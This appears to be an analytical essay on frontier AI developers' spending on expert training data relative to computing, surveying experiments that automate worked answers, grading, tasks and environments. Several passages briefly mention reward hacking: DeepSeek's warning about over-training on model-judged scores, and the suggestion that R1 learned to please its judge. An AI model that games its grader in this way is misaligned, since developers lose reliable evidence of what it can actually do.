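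The discussed $1 billion can be compared with Anthropic's spending on computing over roughly the same period. From January to September 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Spending in the third quarter was 382% higher than a year earlier. Together with the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026, this implies that Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Adding that to the $18.8 billion gives about $21.8 billion for the year from October 2025.

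Not all of this was for developing models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At that share, $1 billion of spending on environments would equal 7 cents for each dollar spent on that computing. The share may have been lower in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, as it does when customer demand exceeds what it has. If only half of the year's computing went to development, the ratio would be 9 cents per dollar. These ratios are close to OpenAI's, but they leave out whatever Anthropic paid experts for work outside environments.

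Anthropic's own use of Claude also makes the ratio of data costs to computing costs harder to interpret. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company said in an amended prospectus that Claude increasingly generates and processes its training data. When Claude takes over work that a contractor used to do, the cost moves from data to computing. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on data and $10 billion on computing, then gives $200 million of the data work to a model that does it with $50 million of computing. Data costs fall from 10 cents per dollar of computing to about 8. The drop might mean that the developer needs less expert knowledge, or only that the model now tidies up notes that experts still write.

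The computing total also doesn't show how Anthropic divides its chips. Anthropic treats them as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it chooses between training, research and customers. It can therefore sign very long contracts without committing to any method of training. By November 2026 it had signed agreements worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contracts with environment makers are far smaller and shorter, so it could stop buying most environments fairly quickly if it changed its mind about them. If it decided to train less, it would still have to pay for the chips but could use them to serve customers.

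Even analysts who specialise in these accounts do not list spending on data separately. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it couldn't separate staff costs either.

### Why data can look more expensive than computing

The computer scientist Daniel Kang argued in 2025 that human data costs more than the computing for a final training run, which produces the version of a model that the developer releases. This can be true even when the ratios are around 10 cents, because a final run is only a small part of the computing a developer buys.

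OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it trained in 2024, is a good case to check. Epoch AI estimates that the final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. With values near the middle of these ranges:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 = $346 million

OpenAI's data costs that year were about $500 million, or $1.45 for each dollar spent on this run and 10 cents for each dollar of the $5 billion that Epoch estimates for all training and research computing. The first ratio is more than 14 times the second, although both use the same data costs.

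Kang's claim may not hold for GPT-4.5, though. If every input is at the low end of Epoch's range, the run cost $130 million and the data cost nearly four times as much, but if every input is at the high end, the run cost $1.19 billion, more than twice as much as the data. These extremes are unlikely, but less extreme combinations can also put the run above $500 million.

The comparison also sets a year's spending on data against the cost of one model's final training run. OpenAI released or announced GPT-4o, o1, o3 and the video model Sora Turbo at around the same time, and some of the $500 million must have paid for data to train them. If half of it went to GPT-4.5, data cost $250 million, or 72 cents for every dollar spent on the final run, and computing was the larger cost. Adding the other models' final runs to the computing total would make the comparison fairer, but the data total would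 still include data that OpenAI bought for experiments, tests and models it never released.

Most of the $5 billion went on computing outside the final runs. Developers first do experimental runs to find out what will work, and some fail. It makes sense to leave out these experiments when estimating what it would cost to train the same model again, with the method known but the data still to buy. But a developer's budget has to include them, because the developer could have spent that money on experts instead.

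Experts contribute to post-training, so one could compare their cost with that of post-training computing alone. This would make data look even more expensive than it does in Kang's comparison. Epoch assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1% and 30% as much computing as training the underlying model. On that assumption, data could easily have cost more than post-training computing in 2024. That would be a poor guide to 2026, because RL has grown since then.

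The gap between the two kinds of ratio should vary between developers. A company that follows the leaders can copy methods they found by experiment, so its final runs should make up a larger share of its research and development computing. Epoch AI tested this with figures MiniMax and Z.ai published when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's figures fitted the prediction, but Z.ai's did not. Epoch considers the evidence inconclusive because there are only three data points.

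## How far training has worked without human experts

Developers pay experts for worked answers, grading, tasks and environments. If models trained just as well without one of these, a developer could stop paying for it. Researchers have tried to replace experts in all four, with very different results.

A stage of training that uses no experts still relies on human knowledge. A developer that hires nobody to write mathematics problems can still use old exam papers, and its model has already learned from a vast amount of human-written text. So for each stage, it matters both whether the training succeeded and what human work it still relied on.

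### Worked answers

The best-known attempt to do without worked answers is R1-Zero, the forerunner of the R1 model that cast doubt on the market for human data in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base, a model with pretraining but no post-training. A program checked the model's final answers, or ran its code against tests, and gave some credit for following a required format. Nobody graded the reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each question, with 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

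The accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer as final. The model also began to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek argues that training on people's worked answers can hold a model back, because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider.

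R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, though, because it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and its reasoning was hard to read. It also followed every instruction in only 46.6% of prompts on IF-Eval, which tests explicit instructions such as word limits. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of curated examples when it trained R1, the model intended for users, and calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". To make them, it kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and had a language model rewrite others the same way. People then checked the results.

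| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard (a model judge compares answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6 |
| V3-Base after imitating the curated examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2 |
| After imitating about 800,000 more examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1, after a final stage of RL | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3 |

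The finished R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so the extra stages did little for competition mathematics. They mostly made the model better at following instructions and giving answers people would want to read. People wrote little of the reasoning even in these stages, because DeepSeek's own model produced the solutions that made up about 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples.

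R1-Zero still depended on a lot of human work. No expert had to show it how to solve a problem, but people had already chosen the problems and worked out most of the answers. The training questions included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. V3-Base had already learned from many web pages about mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of them contained answers by OpenAI's models.

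In office work, where a program often cannot check the result, researchers have replaced the human expert with a stronger model. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Z.ai's GLM-5.3 complete 112,686 machine-made tasks from 612 occupations, then trained three smaller models to imitate its work. The main test was GDPval-AA, which is based on OpenAI's GDPval but uses a model to compare the finished work and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. One of the three models rose from 879 to 1565, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 98% of comparisons with its version before training.

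The best of the three reached 1612, a little below its teacher's 1646. The choice of teacher made a large difference. After training on the same 30,000 tasks, a model that imitated GLM-5.3 reached 1483, while one that imitated DeepSeek's V4 Flash reached 1248. So a developer that is behind can replace expert demonstrations by copying a better model. The developer of the best model has no better model to copy, but it can still collect its own model's successes, as DeepSeek did for R1, if it can reliably recognise them.

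### Grading

Programs can check answers in much of mathematics and coding. For other tasks, developers would like a model to do the grading. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with professionals almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another. But a model that grades existing answers well may still be a poor grader for training, because RL reinforces whatever the grader overrates, and the model being trained gradually learns to produce more of it.

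When training R1, DeepSeek used its V3 model instead of people to judge which answers were better. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a second model that scored R1's answers. Training on these scores improved some test results considerably, but DeepSeek warns that too much of it can lead to reward hacking. It used the scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. For tasks without a reliable score, it used data annotated by people and kept reinforcement learning short.

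R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that final stage. However, DeepSeek had written V3's judging instructions in ArenaHard's format, so part of the gain may come from R1 learning to produce answers that a model with those instructions rates highly.

A rubric gives the judge less room for error, and models can write rubrics too. In *RubricArmor* (2026), models wrote rubrics for 2,000 requests from real chatbot users. Three other models were then trained on these rubrics with GRPO, and all three improved on two general tests of answer quality. GPT-4.1 judged the results, though, so the experiment shows that training on one model's rubrics can produce answers another model rates higher, but not how those rubrics compare with an expert's.

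*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that training on human-written rubrics gave better results than training on synthetic ones on seven of nine measures, and better results than a judge without a rubric on every benchmark. The best results came from starting with human-written rubrics and having a model compare pairs of answers during training to add criteria that the rubrics' writers had missed. A fixed rubric can't cover everything a model will try, and using a model to watch for new tricks costs less than using an expert.

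In medicine, models still write worse rubrics without expert help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on rubrics that several models had written for HealthBench's conversations. The trained models did worse when the rubric writers had no reference answer to draw on. A developer would therefore still need a physician, but might pay for a good answer instead of a rubric and have a model turn the answer into criteria. This would save much of the physician's time, because an answer takes less time to write than a rubric.

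*RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Researchers asked Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, to write rubrics for HealthBench and compared them with those written by physicians. Without examples, the model missed many of the detailed clinical criteria. The comparison relied partly on overlap in wording, which is a rough measure because two good rubrics can phrase the same point differently, but a model judge also rated the match as only moderate. Training the model on physicians' rubrics helped most, but a developer would have to buy those rubrics first.

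None of these experiments gives experts and machines the same budget. Experts would charge about $2.8 million to write rubrics for 2,000 requests, at the earlier estimate of ten hours and roughly $1,400 per rubric. A model could write them for a tiny fraction of that. Even if each expert rubric is better than a model's, a developer could get better results for the same money by using the model, if the savings pay for enough additional machine-made tasks.

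The published cost comparisons don't show how far training can work without human experts, because they compare one automated method with another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, describes training a research agent (a model that searches the web and writes reports) for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier recipe with almost the same average score. Its results suggest that the number of training examples matters. Training on 9,000 examples stopped helping after about one pass, but doubling the number allowed further improvement.

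### Tasks

A model can also set its own problems. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model writes short programs, poses puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output, and tries to solve them. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. The model gets the highest reward for posing puzzles that it solves only occasionally. The system needs no outside problems, but its model has already learned programming from human code during pretraining. The method works only in subjects where a program can check the answers.

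*ASTRA* (2026) describes two related methods that produce tasks for models that use tools. CuES lets an agent explore an environment and makes tasks out of what the agent did there, and GenEnv adjusts the difficulty of tasks as the agent improves.

Web search is well suited to this because a model can look up the answers. DeepSeek produced 50,275 search tasks for its V3.2 model (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). One agent researches an obscure subject and writes a question with an answer. Several others try to answer it, and another agent checks all the answers by searching. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the first agent's answer is right and all the others are wrong. Alibaba claims in its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) that it used no human annotation to make the data for any stage of training a research agent. *QUEST* (2026) describes another agent that trained on fully synthetic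 tasks and came close to, or beat, commercial agents on eight benchmarks. All these agents still rely on facts that people have put on the web.

Legal questions are harder to check. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) started from court opinions and other public legal documents. For each document, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a question and a rubric. A model with 4 billion weights then tried the question five times, and one with 397 billion tried it three times. Kimi used the scores to either accept the question or suggest improvements.

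The first questions were too hard. The small model averaged 15.9% on them and often scored zero on four or five of its five attempts, so GRPO had little or no difference in scores to learn from. An accepted question took about five rounds on average. The small model averaged 28.3% on the accepted questions, and its scores varied more. These rounds adjusted the difficulty, which environment makers otherwise do by hand.

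Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model on 2,800 of these questions and tested it on PRBench-Legal, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.280 |
| Small model, trained on questions that Kimi wrote in one try | 0.377 |
| Small model, trained on questions that Kimi revised | 0.441 |
| The 397-billion-weight model, without this training | 0.404 |

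This is the best evidence that a model can learn professional reasoning from tasks and rubrics that no hired expert wrote. The small model even overtook the larger one. But Kulikov and colleagues compare one kind of machine-made question with another, and lawyers might have written better ones. The documents that Kimi started from also already contained legal analysis by judges and lawyers. Many of these questions would probably be too easy for the leading models.

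The same method helped much less with mathematics and physics. On a benchmark made from existing human-labelled problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.5%. The model was already good at mathematics, and Kulikov and colleagues suggest that it may have been near its limit.

Machine-made tasks also contain many mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had a model look for defects in 5,000 office tasks produced by a simple method. In about a third of them, files contradicted each other, and in a quarter, the material didn't support the required calculation. For instance, a supplier's discount might not match the quantities in the shipping documents. More careful planning, followed by trial attempts and repairs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 3%. The true rates before and after may be higher, since the model could have missed some defects. A model trained on the repaired tasks scored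 1326 on GDPval-AA, compared with 1245 for one trained on the originals.

Adding more tasks also helps less as the number grows. The first 5,000 of Zeng and colleagues' tasks produced 447 of the 686 points that one model gained, and the last 35,000 or so added only 13. Developers pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, so 112,686 tasks would cost between $23 million and $225 million, which few developers would spend on office tasks alone. But 5,000 would cost between $1 million and $10 million. If models learned as much from expert tasks as from machine-made ones, a developer could buy most of the benefit for a small part of its data budget.

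### Environments

For V3.2, DeepSeek also had an agent build complete environments. The agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, and collects data on cities, hotels and restaurants from the web. It then writes tools for looking things up in that data, proposes a simple task, and writes a solution and a program that checks solutions. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checking program. It gradually makes the task harder, adding tools as needed.

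One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. The budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a program can check a finished plan quickly. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

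The tasks were hard enough to be useful. The version of DeepSeek's model that produced them solved only 12% of a sample of 50 on the first try, and GPT-5 solved 62%. A model can set tasks that it usually fails because it builds each one around a solution it already has. It therefore doesn't need a better model to copy, at least for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

To test whether training on these tasks helped elsewhere, DeepSeek trained a model by RL on them alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, including a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. An earlier model trained by RL only on coding and search did not improve on those tests. But DeepSeek didn't compare its environments with ones built by people, so it is unclear how much a developer would lose by replacing its suppliers with such an agent.

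Work from 2026 divides the work of building environments among several agents. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes one agent that searches for documentation of real services, another that designs the database and writes the tools, and a third that tests them and sends back error reports. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns a short description into a full task, with imitation services and scoring rules. It also checks for impossible requests, such as fetching tomorrow's emails, and tries up to three more times before giving up on a task. Scoring is the main bottleneck when people build environments by hand, because each environment needs its own way of checking what the agent did.

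Developers that automate most of this work still rely on people for part of it. For a model released in September 2026, DeepSeek had agents set up environments, attempt the tasks and inspect the results for errors and loopholes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds that employees reported the model's failures on a large scale, and that DeepSeek used those reports to generate new environments. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for engineers, reports a similar approach to semiconductor work. Experts reviewed realistic work scenarios, and an automated process turned them into environments and tasks. In both cases people identify the work worth practising and agents then produce the practice tasks in bulk, so each hour of expert time yields much more training material.

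These systems mostly build databases, simple tools and imitation services, which are much simpler than a faithful copy of a customer-management program.

### Does practice at one job help with another?

A developer could also do without experts in a field if practice in other fields taught the model what it needed. Chetan Rane of Scale AI sees fundamental limits to this kind of transfer, while Beren Millidge of Zyphra expects RL to generalize further. The experiments give some support to each view.

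The most striking positive result comes from *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They trained an open model from Alibaba on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which involved programming. Because the model rarely finished such long tasks, they first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt by the share of criteria it met.

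| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The model seems to have learned better working methods. On the software tasks, it ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and its changes were about a quarter as long as before. It reused existing code more often and was less likely to drop the original requirement while fixing a small problem.

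The gain in software was uneven, though. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, but its score rose by 5.8 percentage points on 731 tasks, or about 42 tasks, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. The experiment covers one model and one training run, and Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating Kimi, which is itself good at programming.

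*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports transfer between more similar tasks. RL on debugging and systems administration, two of the eight kinds of command-line work, also improved a model at data processing and numerical work. Training on four kinds worked as well overall as training on all eight.

Other studies found little transfer, or even harm. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that RL made agents much better in the environments they trained in but often worse in unfamiliar ones. In *Gym-V* (2026), models trained on one game showed limited gains on others, and practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, could make a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. Practice can teach a habit from one game that hurts performance in another. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), RL on mathematics alone brought limited gains outside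 mathematics, although it damaged other skills less than imitation did.

Training on one job seems most likely to help with another when both require the same habits, such as keeping track of a long task and checking the result. That would explain why training on office work helped with software repair while training on coding and search did not help DeepSeek's model with customer service, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. None of these studies tested whether training a model in one licensed profession, such as law, helps it in another, such as medicine. Checking one's work is useful in both, but practice with contracts will not teach a model which drugs are dangerous together.

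### What models can replace in each field

The table below counts a replacement for experts as "shown" if a model improved on an outside test without newly hired experts at that stage, and as "partial" if the replacement works only for some tasks, needs a stronger model, or gives worse results than experts do. Every entry still depends on human knowledge. Even Absolute Zero starts from a model that learned from human writing and code, and professionals wrote the GDPval tasks used to measure progress in office work.

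| What experts supply | Mathematics and code | Office software | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | Shown: R1-Zero learned without them | Partial: a stronger model supplied them | Partial: shown for legal questions only |
| Grading | Shown where a program can check the answer | Partial: programs can check records but not the quality of a report | Partial: model-written rubrics work in law but fall short in medicine |
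| Tasks | Partial: models can set problems, but R1 relied on human ones | Shown, with a model judging the improvement | Partial: shown for law, starting from court documents |
| Environments | Shown: agents set them up from code that people wrote | Partial: simple tools and imitation services | Not shown |

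## What the spending implies about developers' expectations

Models can already replace experts at several stages of training, yet developers keep buying more expert work. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks these purchases reveal what developers really expect. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers pay to build skills into models one at a time. For example, they buy environments that teach a model to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.
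2. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. A new employee picks up a company's software on the job.
3. If models could soon do the same, most of this training would be pointless.
4. Developers know better than outsiders how close their models are to learning on the job, and they would not pay for training that will soon be pointless.
5. So developers do not expect models to learn on the job soon, and they expect to go on needing people who can supply each skill.

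Patel leaves the fourth step mostly unstated, but the argument fails without it.

Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that the model would need new training for the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently, whereas a person would adapt. He expected developers to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

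One objection is that developers need to build only one skill into their models, AI research, because copies of a model with that skill would then work out how models can learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a model without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also points out that a developer with this plan would not need to teach its model how consultants make slides.

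### How much of recent progress came from experts

Patel quotes Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of the recent improvement in models. Forecasters usually credit better algorithms with any progress that more computing power does not explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because the term includes better data.

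Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits its training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to what the benchmarks test. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, about $1 billion each, and guesses that spending on data may be tripling or quadrupling each year, as fast as spending on computing. That guess looks too high, since the combined billings of Scale, Surge and Mercor grew by a third to a half in 2025 and OpenAI's data costs doubled.

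This spending reminds Millidge of earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning directly into code. He reasons that if developers have to teach models human skills one by one, the models still lack some essential ability to learn. He therefore came to expect slightly slower progress, though he calls his case "theoretically just vibes".

He also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

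This supports Millidge's view about data, but it is little evidence about experts, because Patel and Han tested only pretraining, for which developers do not hire experts. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, made this distinction in a debate with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). He thinks pretraining data improved mainly because researchers learned to collect and filter web pages better. The experiment was also tiny. Its largest runs used about 10^19 calculations, and GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as many (about 3 × 10^23).

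In September 2026 Millidge gave data an even larger role. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he said that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on large amounts of selected material. But much of this material is synthetic reasoning written by models, so progress can depend heavily on data without depending as heavily on the people contracting firms hire.

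In the same conversation, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that people would still have to specify what they want even if AI did all the technical work. Post-training teams are large because somebody has to decide how a model should behave in many different situations. For example, a doctor might have to say how a model should break bad news to a patient, even if the model makes better diagnoses than she does. Developers might therefore need experts indefinitely, whether or not models can acquire skills by themselves.

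### Other reasons to keep buying

A developer that expects models to learn from experience still has to give them some initial training. Greenblatt imagines training a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out its situation, manage limited resources and learn quickly from mistakes. The model could then start work at the chipmaker TSMC and learn the job there, without having trained on any of TSMC's tasks. He already sees signs of this ability. He estimates that a leading model can, in an hour, understand an unfamiliar body of code about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

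If Greenblatt is right, a developer might buy Excel tasks because it expects models to learn on the job soon. The tasks would teach the model Excel and also give it practice at learning. The best evidence for this comes from the experiment where practice at office tasks made a model better at repairing software, although other studies found little transfer between environments.

Tasks built by people still contain human knowledge. In the debate, Patel describes environments as expert judgment in codified form. The sales manager's approval task is an example, since the model makes its own attempts but she decided what a correct quote looks like. Developers are buying human knowledge now, but that doesn't settle whether they will keep depending on it, because the amount of expert work needed for each new skill can change. If 100 experts write tasks for one profession, and practice on those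 tasks lets the model learn the next profession from ten experts, the model still uses human knowledge but needs 90% less of it the second time.

Greenblatt thinks something like this is happening. He says environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and have models do much of the building. The sellers also use models heavily. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though those salaries presumably don't include contractors' pay.

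Developers also need products that work now. Suppose a developer spends $300,000 on a copy of a customer-management program, another $300,000 on 300 tasks, and $720,000 on computing power to train on them. If the new skill earns an extra $200,000 a month after running costs, the developer recovers the $1.32 million in less than seven months. The purchase makes sense even if the developer expects models to learn such programs by themselves two years later.

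Patel made the strongest case for this explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published six months after his original essay. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training. Even training this inefficient can be profitable for a model, because a developer can use the trained model in billions of sessions. In the December essay, he had considered a related point, that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. He agreed about common tools such as browsers, but answered that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. This limits how much of a job a developer can cover in advance, but training a model for that part can still be profitable.

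Product needs also explain the consultants' slides. The slides may contribute nothing to automating AI research, but customers pay for them, and the developer can spend that money on research. Schulman added that nobody can predict well when a skill will carry over to tasks outside training, but that training on the tasks that matter reliably helps. A company with a release due next quarter will probably train on those tasks directly.

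Experts can also be useful for measuring progress after they have stopped teaching the model. According to Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on Cursor's own benchmarks every five hours and releases it only if the results have improved. This is a form of learning from use, but it depends on tests that somebody had to design, and in medicine or law a professional would usually have to design them.

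However, measurement probably explains only a small part of the spending on environments. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. If the two kinds of request are about the same size, tests account for between 5% and 9% of purchases.

Finally, a developer may buy data as insurance, because data costs little compared with computing. OpenAI spends roughly ten cents on data for every dollar it spends on computing. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on computing and $1 billion on data, and thinks there is a 20% chance that training without the data would waste half of the computing. The expected waste is 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion, which equals the cost of the data. So the developer could have reason to pay experts even if it is 80% confident that it can do without them.

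Patel and Greenblatt disagree about what the small share means. Patel takes a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for the environment maker Mechanize as a sign of how much developers value this work. Greenblatt answers that, by this reasoning, computing must matter much more, since developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on it. Patel replies that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it.

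Greenblatt and Patel may both be right. Greenblatt claims that undoing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference, which for OpenAI would mean cutting a $1 billion budget to $250 million. Patel's comparison is about cutting the budget to zero. The first few thousand tasks in a profession can be essential even if the latest few thousand add very little. In the experiment with machine-made office tasks, 5,000 tasks produced most of the gain that came from using 112,686.

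### How much rising spending should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, and it shows how much the inference from spending depends on these other reasons. Suppose an observer is undecided about whether a developer expects capability to keep depending on human knowledge or to grow from models' own experience. The observer then learns that the developer's spending on experts has risen.

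For illustration, say that spending would rise with probability 0.95 if the developer expected continued reliance. Given all the other reasons to buy, it might rise with probability 0.8 even if the developer expected models to learn from experience. The probability of continued reliance is then:

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54

The observer has moved from 50% to 54%. The result depends mostly on how likely a believer in experience would be to increase spending:

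| Chance that spending rises if the developer expects learning from experience | Probability of continued reliance after spending rises |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 83% |

Patel's argument requires figures like those in the bottom row, because it assumes that a developer that expected models to learn on the job would hardly ever buy more of this training. But such a developer has good reasons to buy it, so its probability of buying seems closer to 0.8 than to 0.2.

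More observations would help only if they were independent. If a spending increase has a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under the other, an observer would need to see 13 independent increases to go from 50% to 90% confidence in the first hypothesis. Increases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not independent, because the companies compete for the same customers and copy one another's methods.

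If spending did not rise, that would be stronger evidence. On the same numbers, this outcome has a probability of 0.05 under continued reliance and 0.2 under learning from experience, so it would lower the probability of continued reliance from 50% to 20%. Even this evidence could mislead. An observer who treated OpenAI's 2024 forecast of falling data costs as a sign of its expectations would have strongly favoured learning from experience, but within a year OpenAI was forecasting a steep rise.

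### Whether computing power replaces experts or needs more of them

Developers' responses to prices are also evidence of what they expect. Computing tends to become cheaper relative to an expert's time, and how this affects a developer's budget depends on how easily the developer can substitute one for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to experts, a developer that minimises its costs will use about s% more computing for each hour of expert work.

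Let k stand for everything else that affects the balance, such as the training method. The ratio of hours to computing varies as the price ratio to the power −s. Multiplying by the price ratio turns quantities into spending:

expert spending ÷ computing spending = k × (expert price ÷ computing price)^(1 − s)

Suppose a developer spends ten cents on experts for each dollar of computing, and then computing becomes four times cheaper while experts' pay stays the same:

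| s | Change in the ratio | Expert spending per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4^0.5 = 2 | 20 cents |
| 1 | 4^0 = 1 | 10 cents |
| 2 | 4^(−1) = 1/4 | 2.5 cents |

At s = 0.5, computing and expert work mostly complement each other. A model can learn only so much from one merger agreement, so a developer with cheaper computing soon wants more agreements and more lawyers to write them. At s = 2, computing readily replaces the experts. For instance, the developer might have a model draft thousands of agreements, making many attempts at each, and keep only the drafts useful for training.

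OpenAI's figures are not precise enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose that k did not change between 2024 and 2025, and that computing halved in price relative to experts. If the figure rose from 10 cents in 2024 to 11 cents in 2025, s was about 0.85, which would mean that cheaper computing makes experts a larger part of the budget. If it fell from 17 cents to 11 cents, s was about 1.6, which would mean that cheaper computing makes experts a smaller part. Which comparison is right depends on whether OpenAI's reported $9 billion for computing in 2025 includes research.

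A roughly steady share would show that cheaper computing has not yet pushed experts out of the budget. It would not show that s is 1, because the training method may have changed at the same time. If s is 0.5, cutting the price of computing to a quarter doubles spending on experts from 10 to 20 cents per dollar of computing. If models then did half of the work that experts had done for each dollar of computing, k would halve and the ratio would return to 10 cents.

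A steady share wouldn't show what developers expect, either, because the formula describes how a developer responds to current prices and methods. A company could be certain that models will write all their own tasks by 2029 and still need experts in 2026. Patel's example of oil has the same limitation. An economy that would stop without oil this month might switch to other energy sources over several decades.

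### What it would cost to cover every occupation

If developers do have to teach each skill separately, progress might slow because people cannot supply the skills fast enough. Millidge thought that covering all human skill this way would be "inordinately expensive" and take a very long time. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. At an illustrative 1,000 tasks for each, priced at $200 to $2,000, the cost would be:

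800 × 1,000 × $200 = $160 million

800 × 1,000 × $2,000 = $1.6 billion

OpenAI could have bought the cheaper set several times over with its 2025 data budget. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training on 800,000 tasks would cost $1.9 billion, which is more than the price of most versions of the set.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, though:

| Assumption | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 a task | Cost at $2,000 a task |
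|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks per occupation | 800,000 | $160 million | $1.6 billion |
| 10,000 tasks per occupation | 8 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 1,000 per occupation, with half replaced for each of four new models a year | 1.6 million a year | $320 million a year | $3.2 billion a year |
| 10,000 per occupation, replaced at the same rate | 16 million a year | $3.2 billion a year | $32 billion a year |
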